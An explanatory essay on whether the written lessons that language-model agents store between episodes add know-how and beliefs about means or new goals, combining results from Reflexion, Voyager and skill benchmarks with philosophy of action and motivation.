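# Know-how and preferences in the written lessons that AI agents store

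## What a written lesson is and what it might say

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as searching a database, running code or placing an order, and receives the result of each action as text before choosing the next. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. In many agents the weights stay fixed after training, so the model itself retains nothing from its work. The context, which is the text the model processes to produce its next words, starts empty in each run.

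Developers carry information from one run of an agent to the next by storing it as text. At the end of a run, the agent or a second model writes about what happened, and software places that text in the context of a later run. Such a text is called a written lesson, or note, and one run of an agent on one task is called an episode. An agent with notes from earlier episodes in its context can behave quite differently from a copy that has only its instructions, though both have the same weights. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant without memory that re-reads the same documentation every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday.

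Du puts the arrangement into two formulas. Without their time indices, they are:

a = π_θ(x, R(M, x), g)

M′ = U(M, x, a, o, r)

In the upper formula, x is the current input, such as a user's message or a tool's output. M is the whole memory store, R(M, x) is the part the system retrieves for this input, and g is the agent's active goals. The policy π_θ, with weights θ, maps these to an action a. The lower formula gives the new store M′, which depends on the old store, the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward-like signal r. The update operation U can add a line at the end, and in a well-designed system it also summarises, resolves contradictions and deletes. The weights θ stay the same throughout, so the agent learns only through M.

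Du's notation gives goals their own term, separate from memory. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a formula without one in another survey, *From Storage to Experience*. Their agent's action depends on a fixed system instruction, the current observation and the retrieved memory, and they say memory keeps agents on course by holding explicit high-level goals. Both formulas are notation and shouldn't be read as theories of goals, but they put the goal in different places, which matters when a stored note contains a directive.

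### The Reflexion loop

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an early system of this kind, uses three components to produce a lesson. The Actor, a language model, attempts the task. The Evaluator scores the attempt. The Self-Reflection model, also a language model, turns the score into advice.

In each episode, the Actor first works on the task and produces a trajectory, the full sequence of its actions and the observations that followed them. The Evaluator then scores the result, using a method that depends on the task. For factual questions, it compares the answer with the correct one. For programming, the system writes up to six small tests and runs the code against them. For household tasks in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues tried both a language model's judgement and a crude rule that triggered a reflection if the agent repeated an action and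 got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions.

A bare "fail" doesn't show the Actor which of thirty actions was the bad one. So the Self-Reflection model receives the trajectory, the score and the reflections already in memory, and writes a short text on what went wrong and what to do instead. The system adds this text to a long-term memory, which is usually limited to one to three reflections. The environment then resets, and the Actor retries the task with the stored reflections in its context. The cycle repeats until the Evaluator accepts an attempt or the Actor reaches the trial limit.

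In one published example, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first trial it searched several drawers, found the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, and then went to desk 2. It tried twice to use the lamp from there, but nothing happened. In its reflection, the agent blamed the order of its steps, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also recorded where the lamp was and ended with a plan that began "In the next trial, I will go to desk 1, find the lamp". In the second trial the agent went to desk 1, picked up the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

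This short reflection combines a history of the failed attempt, an interpretation of the task, a fact about the room and a resolution. The diagnosis looks doubtful, because in the successful trial the agent again took the mug first. But this time it stayed at the desk with the lamp, so the fact about the lamp's location probably helped most. The aim of examining the mug came from the task statement, which the agent had in both trials.

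Shinn and colleagues define the agent's policy as its memory together with the model's weights, so by their definition every new reflection changes the policy. This leaves open what kind of change it is. An agent may act differently because it has learned a fact, gained an ability, or adopted a new goal.

The lamp's location was worth storing because the next trial took place in the same room. Lessons for other occasions are riskier. Luo and colleagues distinguish reflections, which stay tied to the task that produced them, from rules and skills, which a system extracts from many similar runs and applies to new situations. The scope of a lesson is the set of situations in which the experience behind it justifies using it. A standing rule is a stored directive whose wording applies to all later episodes, but its wording may not match its scope. Luo and colleagues also cover systems that train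 experience into the model's weights, but the result is no longer a written lesson.

### Skills stored as code

Unlike Reflexion's memory, which holds advice, a skill library holds programs. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built one for an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game of mining and building with no set final objective. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later paper, describes the system as three agents. A curriculum agent proposes the next task based on the character's surroundings and possessions, an action agent writes JavaScript code to carry out the task, and a critic agent checks the result.

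The code rarely works on the first try, so the action agent revises it using messages from the game, error reports and the critic's comments. If four rounds of revision do not help, the system moves on to another task. If the critic confirms success, the system saves the program under a name such as craftStoneShovel(), along with an embedding of its description, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, the system uses these embeddings to find the five most relevant programs and adds them to the action agent's prompt, so that the agent can use them as parts of a larger program.

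Reflexion writes advice after failures, whereas Voyager stores only programs that have passed a check. An agent in a later episode has to interpret the advice but can simply run a program. The programs also contain facts about the world. In one example from the Voyager paper, the model tried to make an acacia axe, which does not exist in the game, and after the error message it rewrote the program to make a wooden axe out of acacia planks. An agent that runs the corrected program benefits from that discovery without needing to know about it.

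Voyager's overall aim is stated outside the library, in the curriculum agent's prompt, which includes the line "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible". Adding to the library does not change that line. Past episodes do influence which tasks come up, because the same prompt lists the tasks the agent has completed and failed and specifies that the next task should not be too hard. An agent that has learned to make iron tools will therefore get different tasks from one that has not, even though the instruction to explore is the same.

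### Abilities, beliefs and goals

Know-how is the ability to carry out a task, which is different from knowing facts about it. A cyclist can ride a bicycle but may be unable to explain how it stays upright. Voyager's library, together with a model that can use it, gives the agent the know-how to make shovels.

A means-belief is a factual belief that some action brings about some outcome, for example that switching on the lamp while holding the mug will complete the task. It can be true or false, and it doesn't motivate action by itself. A traveller who believes that a road leads to the harbour will take it only if she has some reason to go there.

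That reason is her goal. A goal is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about. It is final if the agent pursues it for itself and instrumental if the agent pursues it for what it leads to. In the mug example, reaching desk 1 was an instrumental goal that depended on a means-belief about the lamp. Agents pick up and drop instrumental goals all the time as they learn facts, and this doesn't change what they are ultimately after, whereas a new final goal would. The two kinds of goal are hard to tell apart in practice, because a transcript that shows an agent working towards an outcome seldom shows why the agent was pursuing it.

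A preference is a ranking of outcomes that shows in what the agent chooses. Preferences compare outcomes, which goals need not do. A buyer may prefer early delivery to late and a low price to a high one, and then has to decide how many days' delay a discount is worth. Du's survey gives an example in which the user's preference could be confused with the agent's. After a user has corrected the date format three times, a system may condense the three events into the record "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". Du classes this record as semantic memory, which is general knowledge detached from particular events. Episodic memory holds the events themselves, and procedural memory holds reusable skills. The record describes the user's preference, and an agent that follows it may have no preference of its own about dates.

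Two other explanations of behaviour involve no new goal. A routine is an action that a familiar situation triggers regardless of how much the outcome is now valued, as when a commuter turns towards the office on her day off. Compliance is acting on a note because the agent takes it to express what is wanted by a user or by the operator, the person or company that put the agent to work. A compliant agent already has the goal of doing what the operator wants, and the note only affects its idea of what that is.

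When people apply these words to a language model, they describe how it acts and how it would act in other circumstances. They don't have to assume that it feels anything or wants things as a person does.

### The shopper and the detective

Some of the difficulty in sorting notes into these kinds comes from language in general. In Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. In the retelling in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, the man's wife has given him the list, and by the time he reaches the checkout the two lists contain the same items.

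The shopper's list and the detective's list nevertheless do different jobs. Suppose "butter" is on both lists but margarine is in the basket. The detective has made a false record, and the shopper has bought the wrong thing. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the detective removes the mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper by changing what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The detective's list, like any report, is meant to match the world, while the shopper's list, like an order, is meant to make someone change the world to match it.

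Anscombe added that the shopper's list stands in the same relation to his purchases whether his wife wrote it as an order or he wrote it to express his own intention. This matters for agents that leave notes for themselves, because an agent in a later episode does not remember writing the note and reads it as text in its context, perhaps beside instructions from the operator. It might treat the note as its own intention, as somebody's order or as a report of what happened. If the husband found the detective's list on the kitchen table a week later and took it for this week's shopping, he would be treating a record as an order, though its wording had not changed.

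The grammar of a sentence doesn't always show whether it is meant as a statement or a command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat, and that the words "shut the door" give no command inside "I intend to shut the door". "You're standing on my foot" is a statement in form, but the speaker usually wants the other person to move. Listeners rely on tone and circumstances, and for a command they also need to know whether the speaker has any authority. A stored note may reach its reader without this context, with no author, date or reason attached.

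A representation can also have more than one direction of fit. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's example is the honeybee's dance, which both indicates where nectar is and sends other bees to it, with no separate belief and desire in between. A note could likewise be both a report and a directive.

### "Order parts from supplier B"

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer instructs its purchasing agent to keep the assembly line supplied with parts. One week, supplier A delivers late and supplier B delivers within two days. At the end of the episode, the agent stores the note "Order parts from supplier B". The following week, the software loads the note into a new episode, and the agent orders from B.

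Perhaps the note worked as a belief about means, with its reason left out. The agent wants parts quickly and the note leads it to believe that B is the fastest source, so ordering from B becomes an instrumental goal. The note may still be a poor one, because it covers all parts in all weeks, while the evidence is that B was fast in one week, possibly with one sort of part. The agent's belief would then go beyond the evidence, but its aims would be unchanged.

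The agent may also have adopted business for B as a goal. It would then try to send orders to B and would rank that outcome above others, giving delivery time little or no weight. The first week's experience doesn't support such a goal, because a late delivery from A is evidence about A's speed, not a reason to care about B's sales. But by the second week the agent no longer has that experience, only the directive, which mentions B but not speed.

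The agent may instead be following a routine. When a request for parts comes in and the familiar sentence is in its context, it orders from B, without estimating delivery times or caring how B fares. It would place the same order even if nobody had any use for the parts.

Finally, the agent may be complying. It finds an imperative sentence near its instructions and presumes that the operator wants B, maybe because of a contract it has not seen. Its goal of serving the operator has not changed. The note has added a belief about the operator's wishes, which is false because the operator never expressed a view about B.

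In the second week the order is the same on all four readings, and it would differ between them only if circumstances changed, for instance if B became the slower supplier. More than one reading can also be true at once, as when an agent both believes that B is fast and presumes that the operator favours it. Which reading is correct matters to an operator who wants to correct the agent, because new delivery figures should fix a mistaken belief about speed but would be irrelevant if the agent wanted B to get the business.

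A text that an agent stores for itself may give it a goal, or may only improve the means and beliefs with which it pursues the goals it already has. One view is that lessons add know-how and beliefs about means, while the goals come from the agent's instructions and its trained weights. A rival view holds that what an agent pursues depends on the model and its stored text together, so a note that steers the agent towards an outcome across many episodes can itself be one of the agent's goals. Sceptics about both views reply that neither the wording of a note nor the behaviour that follows it settles whether the note supplies a means or a goal.

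## How much know-how can be written down

If knowing how to do something amounts to knowing certain facts, an agent could write those facts down in one episode and have the ability in the next. Otherwise, a written lesson can only help an agent that already has most of the ability. Philosophers have argued about this question as it applies to people since the 1940s, and since 2023 researchers have measured how written lessons affect language-model agents.

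### Ryle's regress

In a 1945 lecture and then in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means applying facts one knows. In one of his examples, a clever chess player could tell a stupid opponent every rule and maxim she can think of, and he could learn them by heart and still play badly. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Ryle denies that any set of truths would make the stupid player clever.

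Ryle also argued that if doing anything intelligently required first considering a fact about how to do it, the result would be an infinite regress. People can consider facts well or badly, since they may pick a maxim that doesn't suit the situation. To do it well, a person would first have to consider a fact about how to consider facts, and before that another, so she would never get started. Ryle concluded that knowing how is an ability and not a stock of truths.

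An agent with a hundred stored notes has to work out which ones bear on the present task and how to apply them to it. A developer could add a note on how to use the notes, but the agent would have to apply that one too. At some point it has to use a note sensibly without further written guidance, and an agent with fixed weights gets that ability from training.

### Stanley and Williamson's reply

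In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's distinction. Following Carl Ginet, they replied that using a fact need not be a separate, deliberate act. Someone who turns a doorknob and pushes uses her knowledge that this opens the door, without putting it into words. If people can use facts automatically, the regress does not arise.

Critics doubt that this is enough. *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that automatic mechanisms cannot adequately explain skilled action. In *Against Intellectualism*, Alva Noë thinks a regress argument similar to Ryle's succeeds, though he doesn't defend Ryle's own. Ryle's view also has a difficulty, because if using a fact takes know-how, it is unclear why using know-how shouldn't take more know-how.

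On Stanley and Williamson's account, a person knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. The obvious objection is that a beginner may believe an instructor who points at a swimmer and truthfully says "that is a way you could swim too", and still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner knows the right fact but doesn't think of it in a practical way. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to explain "practical" by comparing this way of thinking to a computer program. A program breaks a task down into operations that the system can already execute, and someone who thinks of swimming practically has broken it down into movements she can already make. Other philosophers suspect that the practical way of thinking is just know-how itself.

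Unlike the beginner at the pool, a language model can already fill in most web forms by the time it reads a note about filling them in. Ryle's view implies that the note can give the model a fact or a reminder, which it uses with an ability it already had. For Stanley and Williamson, the note may complete the model's know-how, provided the model can carry out the method described. Both views therefore predict that the same text will help some readers and not others. If an agent fails a task, reads one page and then succeeds, Stanley and Williamson can say it learned how to do the task. Ryle would say it learned a fact, since he held that "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". Test scores are unlikely to settle that disagreement, but they can show how much a text improves performance, and for which readers.

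### Reflexion's results in 2023

Shinn and colleagues' Reflexion agent retried failed tasks using advice it had written for itself. In the ALFWorld household simulator, it solved 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials. Its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that retried without written advice, which stopped improving after six or seven trials. The results below are for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. HotPotQA consists of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the other tests are collections of programming problems.

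| Test | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, agent searches Wikipedia | 39% | 51% |
| HotPotQA, relevant passages supplied | 68% | 80% |
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | 60% | 68% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode, hard problems, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% |

On HotPotQA, agents that retried without written reflections never solved a question they had failed the first time, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gains. Agents that saw both their previous attempt and a written reflection scored 8 points higher than agents that saw only the previous attempt.

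Shinn and colleagues also tested the system on the 50 Rust problems with parts removed. Without written reflection, the score stayed at GPT-4's 60%. Without tests, it dropped to 52%, because the agent could no longer tell whether its code was already correct and damaged working programs. With both, it reached 68%. Each difference is just four problems, so the exact sizes mean little, but it makes sense that explaining an error helps only if there was one.

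Reflexion did not help in WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. The researchers stopped the test on 100 requests after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They blamed the task's need for varied exploration. In ALFWorld the agent can see which actions are possible, but in WebShop it has to think of a search phrase that works, and it learns little from a failed search about which phrase would work better.

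### Lessons for tasks the agent has not seen

Reflexion's agents used each lesson only to retry the same task. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether lessons also help with later, different tasks. Its agent receives tasks one after another and never sees the correct answers. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, and the system extracts several short items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. For a new task, the system retrieves items from similar past tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions.

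On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-Bench-Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, Flash gained 4.6 points and Pro gained 3.4. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

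The lessons also helped on more distant tasks. In Mind2Web, another web test, Ouyang and colleagues included websites from unfamiliar domains. On these sites, the lessons raised the share of correct steps from 31.9% to 36.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gain of 4.7 points was close to the 4.6-point gain where only the task was new. The agent still completed only 1.6% of whole tasks in unfamiliar domains, up from 1.0%.

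### Skills written by people and by agents

Many agents now use "skills" in a common file format. A skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates and reference material. Skills written by human experts show how much text can help a model without changing its weights, although they are not lessons from the agent's own experience.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 professional tasks, with and without human-written skills. Automatic tests checked the results. The skills had to cover a class of problems and could not contain the answer to the task. They raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved.

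For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills in one session, then attempt the task with them in a fresh session.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

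These figures are weak evidence about lessons from experience, because the prompt told the writing agent not to solve the task. The agent had no attempt to learn from and could only write down what it already believed. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving agent also never opened or mentioned the skills. In an earlier edition of the benchmark, which *SoK* (2026) summarises, self-written skills lowered scores by an average of only 1.3 points. The larger loss in the later edition doesn't show that agents have become worse at writing skills, because the two editions used different agents and the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026).

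*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing lessons from experience. In one of its methods, an agent writes a skill, attempts an example task with it, reviews the attempt and revises the skill. A single agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used the finished skills on several variants of each task. It passed 10.2% of the time without skills, 31.1% with skills revised in this way and 74.5% with human-written ones. The gap between revised and human-written skills partly reflects how the researchers chose their 20 tasks, since they kept only those that the agent usually failed without a skill and could solve with the human-written one. But skills written in one go, without a trial, worked almost as well as the revised ones, with a pass rate of 30.4%, so the attempt and review added very little useful know-how to the written skills.

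*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of 100 related tasks, with feedback after each. Across the two models and three domains compared, agents that started afresh on every task averaged 0.469 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents that kept the earlier tasks and feedback in their context averaged 0.585, and agents that also maintained a library of skills averaged 0.582. The agents learned from experience, but condensing it into skills added nothing on average. A library might still help once the history is too long to fit in the context, which this comparison didn't test.

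### How lessons go wrong

Some lessons contain a wrong diagnosis. In one SkillsBench task, the agent had to calculate the mass of a scanned object. The self-written skill contained a warning that the coordinates were in millimetres and a script that converted them. Both solving agents ran the script and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, although every other step was correct. The human-written skill contained a warning against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the task may have been ambiguous, but neither agent had checked the units.

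Other lessons are too general to act on. Zhong and colleagues gave a skill-writing model one, three or five examples of a task. Accuracy was 56.7% with one example, 23.3% with three and 27.8% with five, although they had expected more examples to help. They suggest that, to cover all the examples, the model left out the details that made the skill useful. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model and only three tasks. SkillsBench found a similar pattern, with gains of about 20 points for short and medium-length skills and 0.7 points for the longest, though only five tasks had skills that long.

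Even a correct skill can do harm outside its scope. Human-written skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Li and colleagues compared runs on such tasks and found skills that prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would do, or that displaced a better approach the agent would have taken without the skill. They recommend that skill writers state when a method applies and give a simpler alternative.

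Lessons also depend on how success and failure are judged. This explains Reflexion's loss on MBPP in Python. The agent wrote its own tests and stopped when its program passed them, but 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. ReasoningBank seems less sensitive to such errors. Its judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, and success rates hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time. This is likely because a false pass in Reflexion ends work on the task, while a misjudged episode in ReasoningBank only adds a few doubtful items to a large store.

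Repeatedly revising the same text is less reliable. When Zhong and colleagues had an agent revise its skills over four rounds without outside help, accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply. Accuracy kept rising when the agent received hints from a teacher that could see the human-written skills. They ran this longer test with only one model on one category of tasks. In their main comparison, which used six models and fewer rounds, the teacher's hints gave slightly worse results than self-revision.

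### Prose and code

Code avoids part of Ryle's problem because a computer can execute a stored program without the agent having to interpret each instruction, as it would with prose. The agent only has to choose the right program and give it the right inputs. Voyager's Minecraft programs work this way, and so do scripts inside skills. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks on which human-written skills helped most, and a recurring feature was a ready-made script with sensible default settings instead of only a description of the method.

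Agents rarely write such scripts for themselves. Zhong and colleagues found that about a third of the human-written skills included scripts, compared with at most 1.1% of the skills from any of their automatic methods. This may be one reason the human-written ones worked better, though they also covered far more of the necessary steps.

But a program also repeats its author's mistakes, as the script for the scanned object did, and it can't adjust to changes its author didn't foresee. In the purchasing example, a program that sends every order to supplier B will keep doing so after B slows down. If the lesson is instead a sentence recording that B delivered within two days one week, a reader can compare that with the latest figures. Guan and colleagues found a similar trade-off for skills in general. Agents with a skill library did better on questions with one exact answer, while agents with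 only their history usually did better on open-ended ones. The researchers suspect that skills tie agents too closely to their earlier solutions.

### What the weights have to supply

The largest improvements in SkillsBench came from information that a capable agent lacked. In one task, agents had to use records of river flow to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they tried improvised statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. The human-written skill named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for this and gave the commands for fitting it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. The agents could already handle data and run Python, and the skill would have been useless to a reader who couldn't. In mathematics and software engineering, where models have probably seen most of the standard methods in training, skills added only 10 to 12 points, compared with 29 in natural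 science.

Weak models benefit less from written lessons. Reflexion did not improve the HumanEval score of StarChat-beta, a small open model, which stayed at 26%. Shinn and colleagues concluded that useful self-correction emerges only in stronger models. In SkillsBench, the weakest model gained the least from human-written skills, 4.1 points. But some of the strongest models gained less than middling ones, perhaps because they already knew more of what the skills contained. Written skills can also make up for some difference in ability. MiniMax M2.7, one of the weaker models, passed 34.9% of the time with skills, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 did without them.

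The reader also has to recognise when a text is relevant. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance on 84 SkillsBench tasks dropped substantially when agents had to decide whether to load the human-written skills, and again when they had to pick them out from irrelevant ones. In SkillsBench itself, agents usually opened the human-written skills but still failed about half the time.

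A written lesson can add a missing fact, a method, a warning or a working program, and this can have a large effect on an agent's performance. But the agent still depends on its model's weights for the ability to recognize when the lesson applies, carry out its steps and notice when it is wrong. This fits Ryle's view that a text helps someone who is already competent. Stanley and Williamson can accept it too, because they hold that a method gives know-how only to someone who can think of it in a practical way.

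## The view that lessons supply means and leave goals alone

The simplest view is that a written lesson only helps an agent pursue goals it already has from its instructions and training. The case for this view is a reconstruction, based partly on the design of systems like Reflexion and partly on a theory of motivation that philosophers developed for people. Shinn and colleagues call Reflexion's stored reflections "self-hints", which fits this view, but they were describing an engineering method, not arguing about goals.

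### A standard the lessons leave alone

In Reflexion, an Evaluator scores each attempt and a Self-Reflection model turns the score into advice. In symbols:

r = M_e(τ)

s = M_sr(τ, r, mem)

Here τ is the trajectory, M_e the Evaluator, r the score, M_sr the Self-Reflection model, s the new lesson and mem the lessons already in memory. Only the lower formula includes memory. A stored lesson can therefore change the score by changing what the agent does, but the same trajectory would get the same score whatever the memory contained. When the Evaluator checks an answer against the correct one, the lessons don't affect which answer is correct.

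This suggests that the lessons, however they are worded, are conditional advice about what to do in order to score well. Such advice should change when the scoring standard changes. Suppose the operator of the purchasing agent scores each week on speed of delivery, and the agent stores "Order parts from supplier B". If the operator had scored the same week on price, and supplier A was cheaper, the agent would have stored a note in favour of A.

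However, an agent's goals may change even if its evaluator stays fixed. A pupil whose essays earn marks for long words may come to like long words for their own sake, although the marking scheme never changed. A fixed evaluator explains why the agent wrote a certain lesson, but it doesn't determine what a later reader does with it, especially as the text usually leaves out the condition "to score well". The view also needs to explain what it takes for a piece of information to motivate an agent.

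### Beliefs need desires

The Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, holds in its usual modern form that a belief moves someone to act only together with a desire she has independently of that belief. Michael Smith (1987) gave the theory an influential defence in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*.

The theory is about what moves people, which can differ from what they ought to do. *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Holton, 2009), a set of lecture notes on Smith's paper, gives the example of someone standing on another person's foot. He has a good reason to get off. If he stays, his motivating reason may be a desire to hurt the other person and a belief that standing there hurts.

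Smith's argument starts from the idea that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal. When she sees that the world doesn't match her goal, she tends to keep the goal and try to change the world, whereas she tends to lose a belief when she sees that it is false. Since desires have the direction of fit that goals require, and beliefs have the opposite one, Smith concludes that every motivating reason includes a desire. He treats a desire as a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs, and denies that it has to come with a particular feeling. We can therefore apply the theory to a program that places orders without deciding whether the program feels anything.

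On this theory, the sentence "B delivers within two days" leads the purchasing agent to order from B only because the agent already seeks quick deliveries. An agent whose task is to list late suppliers could read the same sentence and order nothing.

Smith's way of separating beliefs from desires has exceptions. In 2001 the philosophers Sobel and Copp described a basketball fan who stops wanting his team to win as soon as it falls behind, so his desire changes with the facts as a belief should. They also described a man who believes his lottery number will come up tonight, even though he has never won anything. So an agent that sticks to a note despite contrary evidence may have acquired a goal from it, or may just be stubborn about a fact.

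Holton has a different worry, that the theory becomes empty if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire. He cites Warren Quinn's example of a man who compulsively switches on every radio he can find but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. Most people would hesitate to say that he wants the radios on. Whenever an agent acts on a note, a Humean can likewise claim that the agent already had a suitable desire, if only to follow its notes. That claim explains something only if the supposed desire also affects the agent's behavior elsewhere, for example when a note conflicts with the operator's instructions.

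### One reader for every manual

When an agent's weights are fixed, the same model reads every note. Its training has already shaped how far it follows operators, what it refuses to do and how it treats advice, and storing a lesson changes none of this. If the agent then behaves differently, the natural explanation is that it is applying an old disposition to new information. The agent is in some ways like a woman who reads a locksmith's manual. She learns how to open a door without a key, but whether she goes on to start a business or burgle a house depends largely on what she wanted beforehand.

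One weakness of the comparison is that the woman comes to the manual with years of memories and plans, while an agent starts an episode with only its weights, its instructions and its notes. The instructions are text interpreted by the same weights as the notes, yet an instruction like "keep the assembly line supplied" clearly gives the purchasing agent a goal. So a text can supply a goal even when fixed weights interpret it.

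A defender of the view can reply that the instruction comes from the operator, whom the model was trained to serve, while the lesson is only the agent's own record. This distinction is reasonable, but it matters only if the model makes it. Models might differ in whether they treat their notes as evidence or as orders, and the same model might do either depending on where the software places the notes.

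### Lessons about what is good

Some lessons may be about what is good rather than about means. Suppose the purchasing agent stores the sentence "It is good when supplier B gets the order" and believes it in the next episode. If believing that something is good is the same as desiring it, the agent has stored a desire, and the Humean part of the case fails.

In *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988), David Lewis describes a case that seems to favour this possibility. Your philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. Your belief seems to have moved you against your desire.

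Lewis replies that desires can be warm or cold. You look forward to having Neiss as a colleague, which is a warm desire, but you also have a cold desire to hire the best candidate, and the cold desire decided your vote. A Humean can likewise say that the purchasing agent already had a cold, general desire to bring about whatever is good, and learned from the note that orders for B are good.

The alternative is a single state that is both a belief and a desire, which philosophers call a "besire". Smith thinks besires are incoherent because no state can have both directions of fit. Holton thinks this doesn't follow, since the belief and the desire would have different contents. Someone who believes that racism is wrong is disposed to reduce the amount of racism, not to change the world so that racism is no longer wrong. Similarly, the agent could believe the sentence about B, and remain open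 to correction, while being disposed to send B more orders. Holton thinks Smith is left with the weaker objection that besires explain nothing that separate beliefs and desires don't.

In his later work, Smith allowed a close connection between belief and desire. As Holton summarises it, to judge an action good is to judge that one would desire to do it if one were fully rational, and a rational agent will come to desire what it judges it would desire. The belief and the desire are still separate states, so this is consistent with the Humean theory. But it weakens the view that lessons leave goals alone, because a stored sentence that isn't a desire might still produce one each time the agent reads it.

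### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Lewis argued that desires cannot simply be beliefs about what is good. He used decision theory, which represents a rational agent's beliefs as probabilities, called credences, and its desires as numerical values. Campbell (2017) sets out the steps of the argument clearly in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, although he thinks it fails.

Let A be a claim, such as "B gets the next order", and let A° be the claim that A would be good. C(A°) is the agent's credence in A°, and V(A) is how much the agent values A, on a scale from 0 to 1.

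1. If desire is belief about goodness, then V(A) = C(A°). An agent that is 70% sure that an order for B would be good values that order at 0.7.
2. Learning that A is true should not change how much the agent values A. To ask how desirable A is, one already has to consider the case in which A is true.
3. The equation in step 1 must still hold after the agent learns A. Its credence that A is good is then C(A° | A), the credence in A° given A, so its value for A is also C(A° | A).
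4. By step 2 the value before and after must be the same, so C(A° | A) = C(A°). In other words, A and A° must be probabilistically independent, which means that learning A makes A° neither more nor less likely.
5. But the agent can lose this independence simply by learning something else.

Suppose the agent at first thinks B is as likely as not to get the order, and that it is as likely as not that this would be good. Then a reliable source tells it that at least one of the claims A and A° is true.

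| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| B gets the order, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| B gets the order, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| B does not get the order, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| B does not get the order, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the news, the agent's credence that an order for B would be good was 1/2, both overall and given that B gets the order. The news rules out the last row, and the agent spreads that row's credence evenly over the other three. A° is true in two of those three rows, so C(A°) rises to 2/3. B gets the order in two of them, and the order is good in only one of those two, so C(A° | A) is still 1/2. By step 1, the agent now values the order at 2/3. If it then learned that B would get the order, it would have to lower that value to 1/2, which would violate step 2.

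The same thing happens with other starting credences, except in trivial cases such as an agent that is already certain. To keep the equation, the agent would have to stop revising its beliefs in the normal way when it got new evidence. Lewis preferred to give up the equation.

### Replies to Lewis

Huw Price proposed a small change in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989). As Campbell reports it, the value of A becomes the credence that A is good given that A is true: V(A) = C(A° | A). In the example, this value is 1/2 both before and after the news. It also stays at 1/2 if the agent learns A, because it is already conditional on A. Independence is no longer necessary, and the agent's desires still depend entirely on its beliefs about what is good.

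Lewis answered in 1996 that Price's version amounts to saying that all rational agents value things by how likely they make a single objective good. Two rational agents with the same starting credences and evidence would then have to want the same things. Lewis thought this was much stronger than the position he had set out to discuss, but he did not try to refute it. Campbell replies that the good need not be the same for everyone, so two agents could have the same evidence and still want different things.

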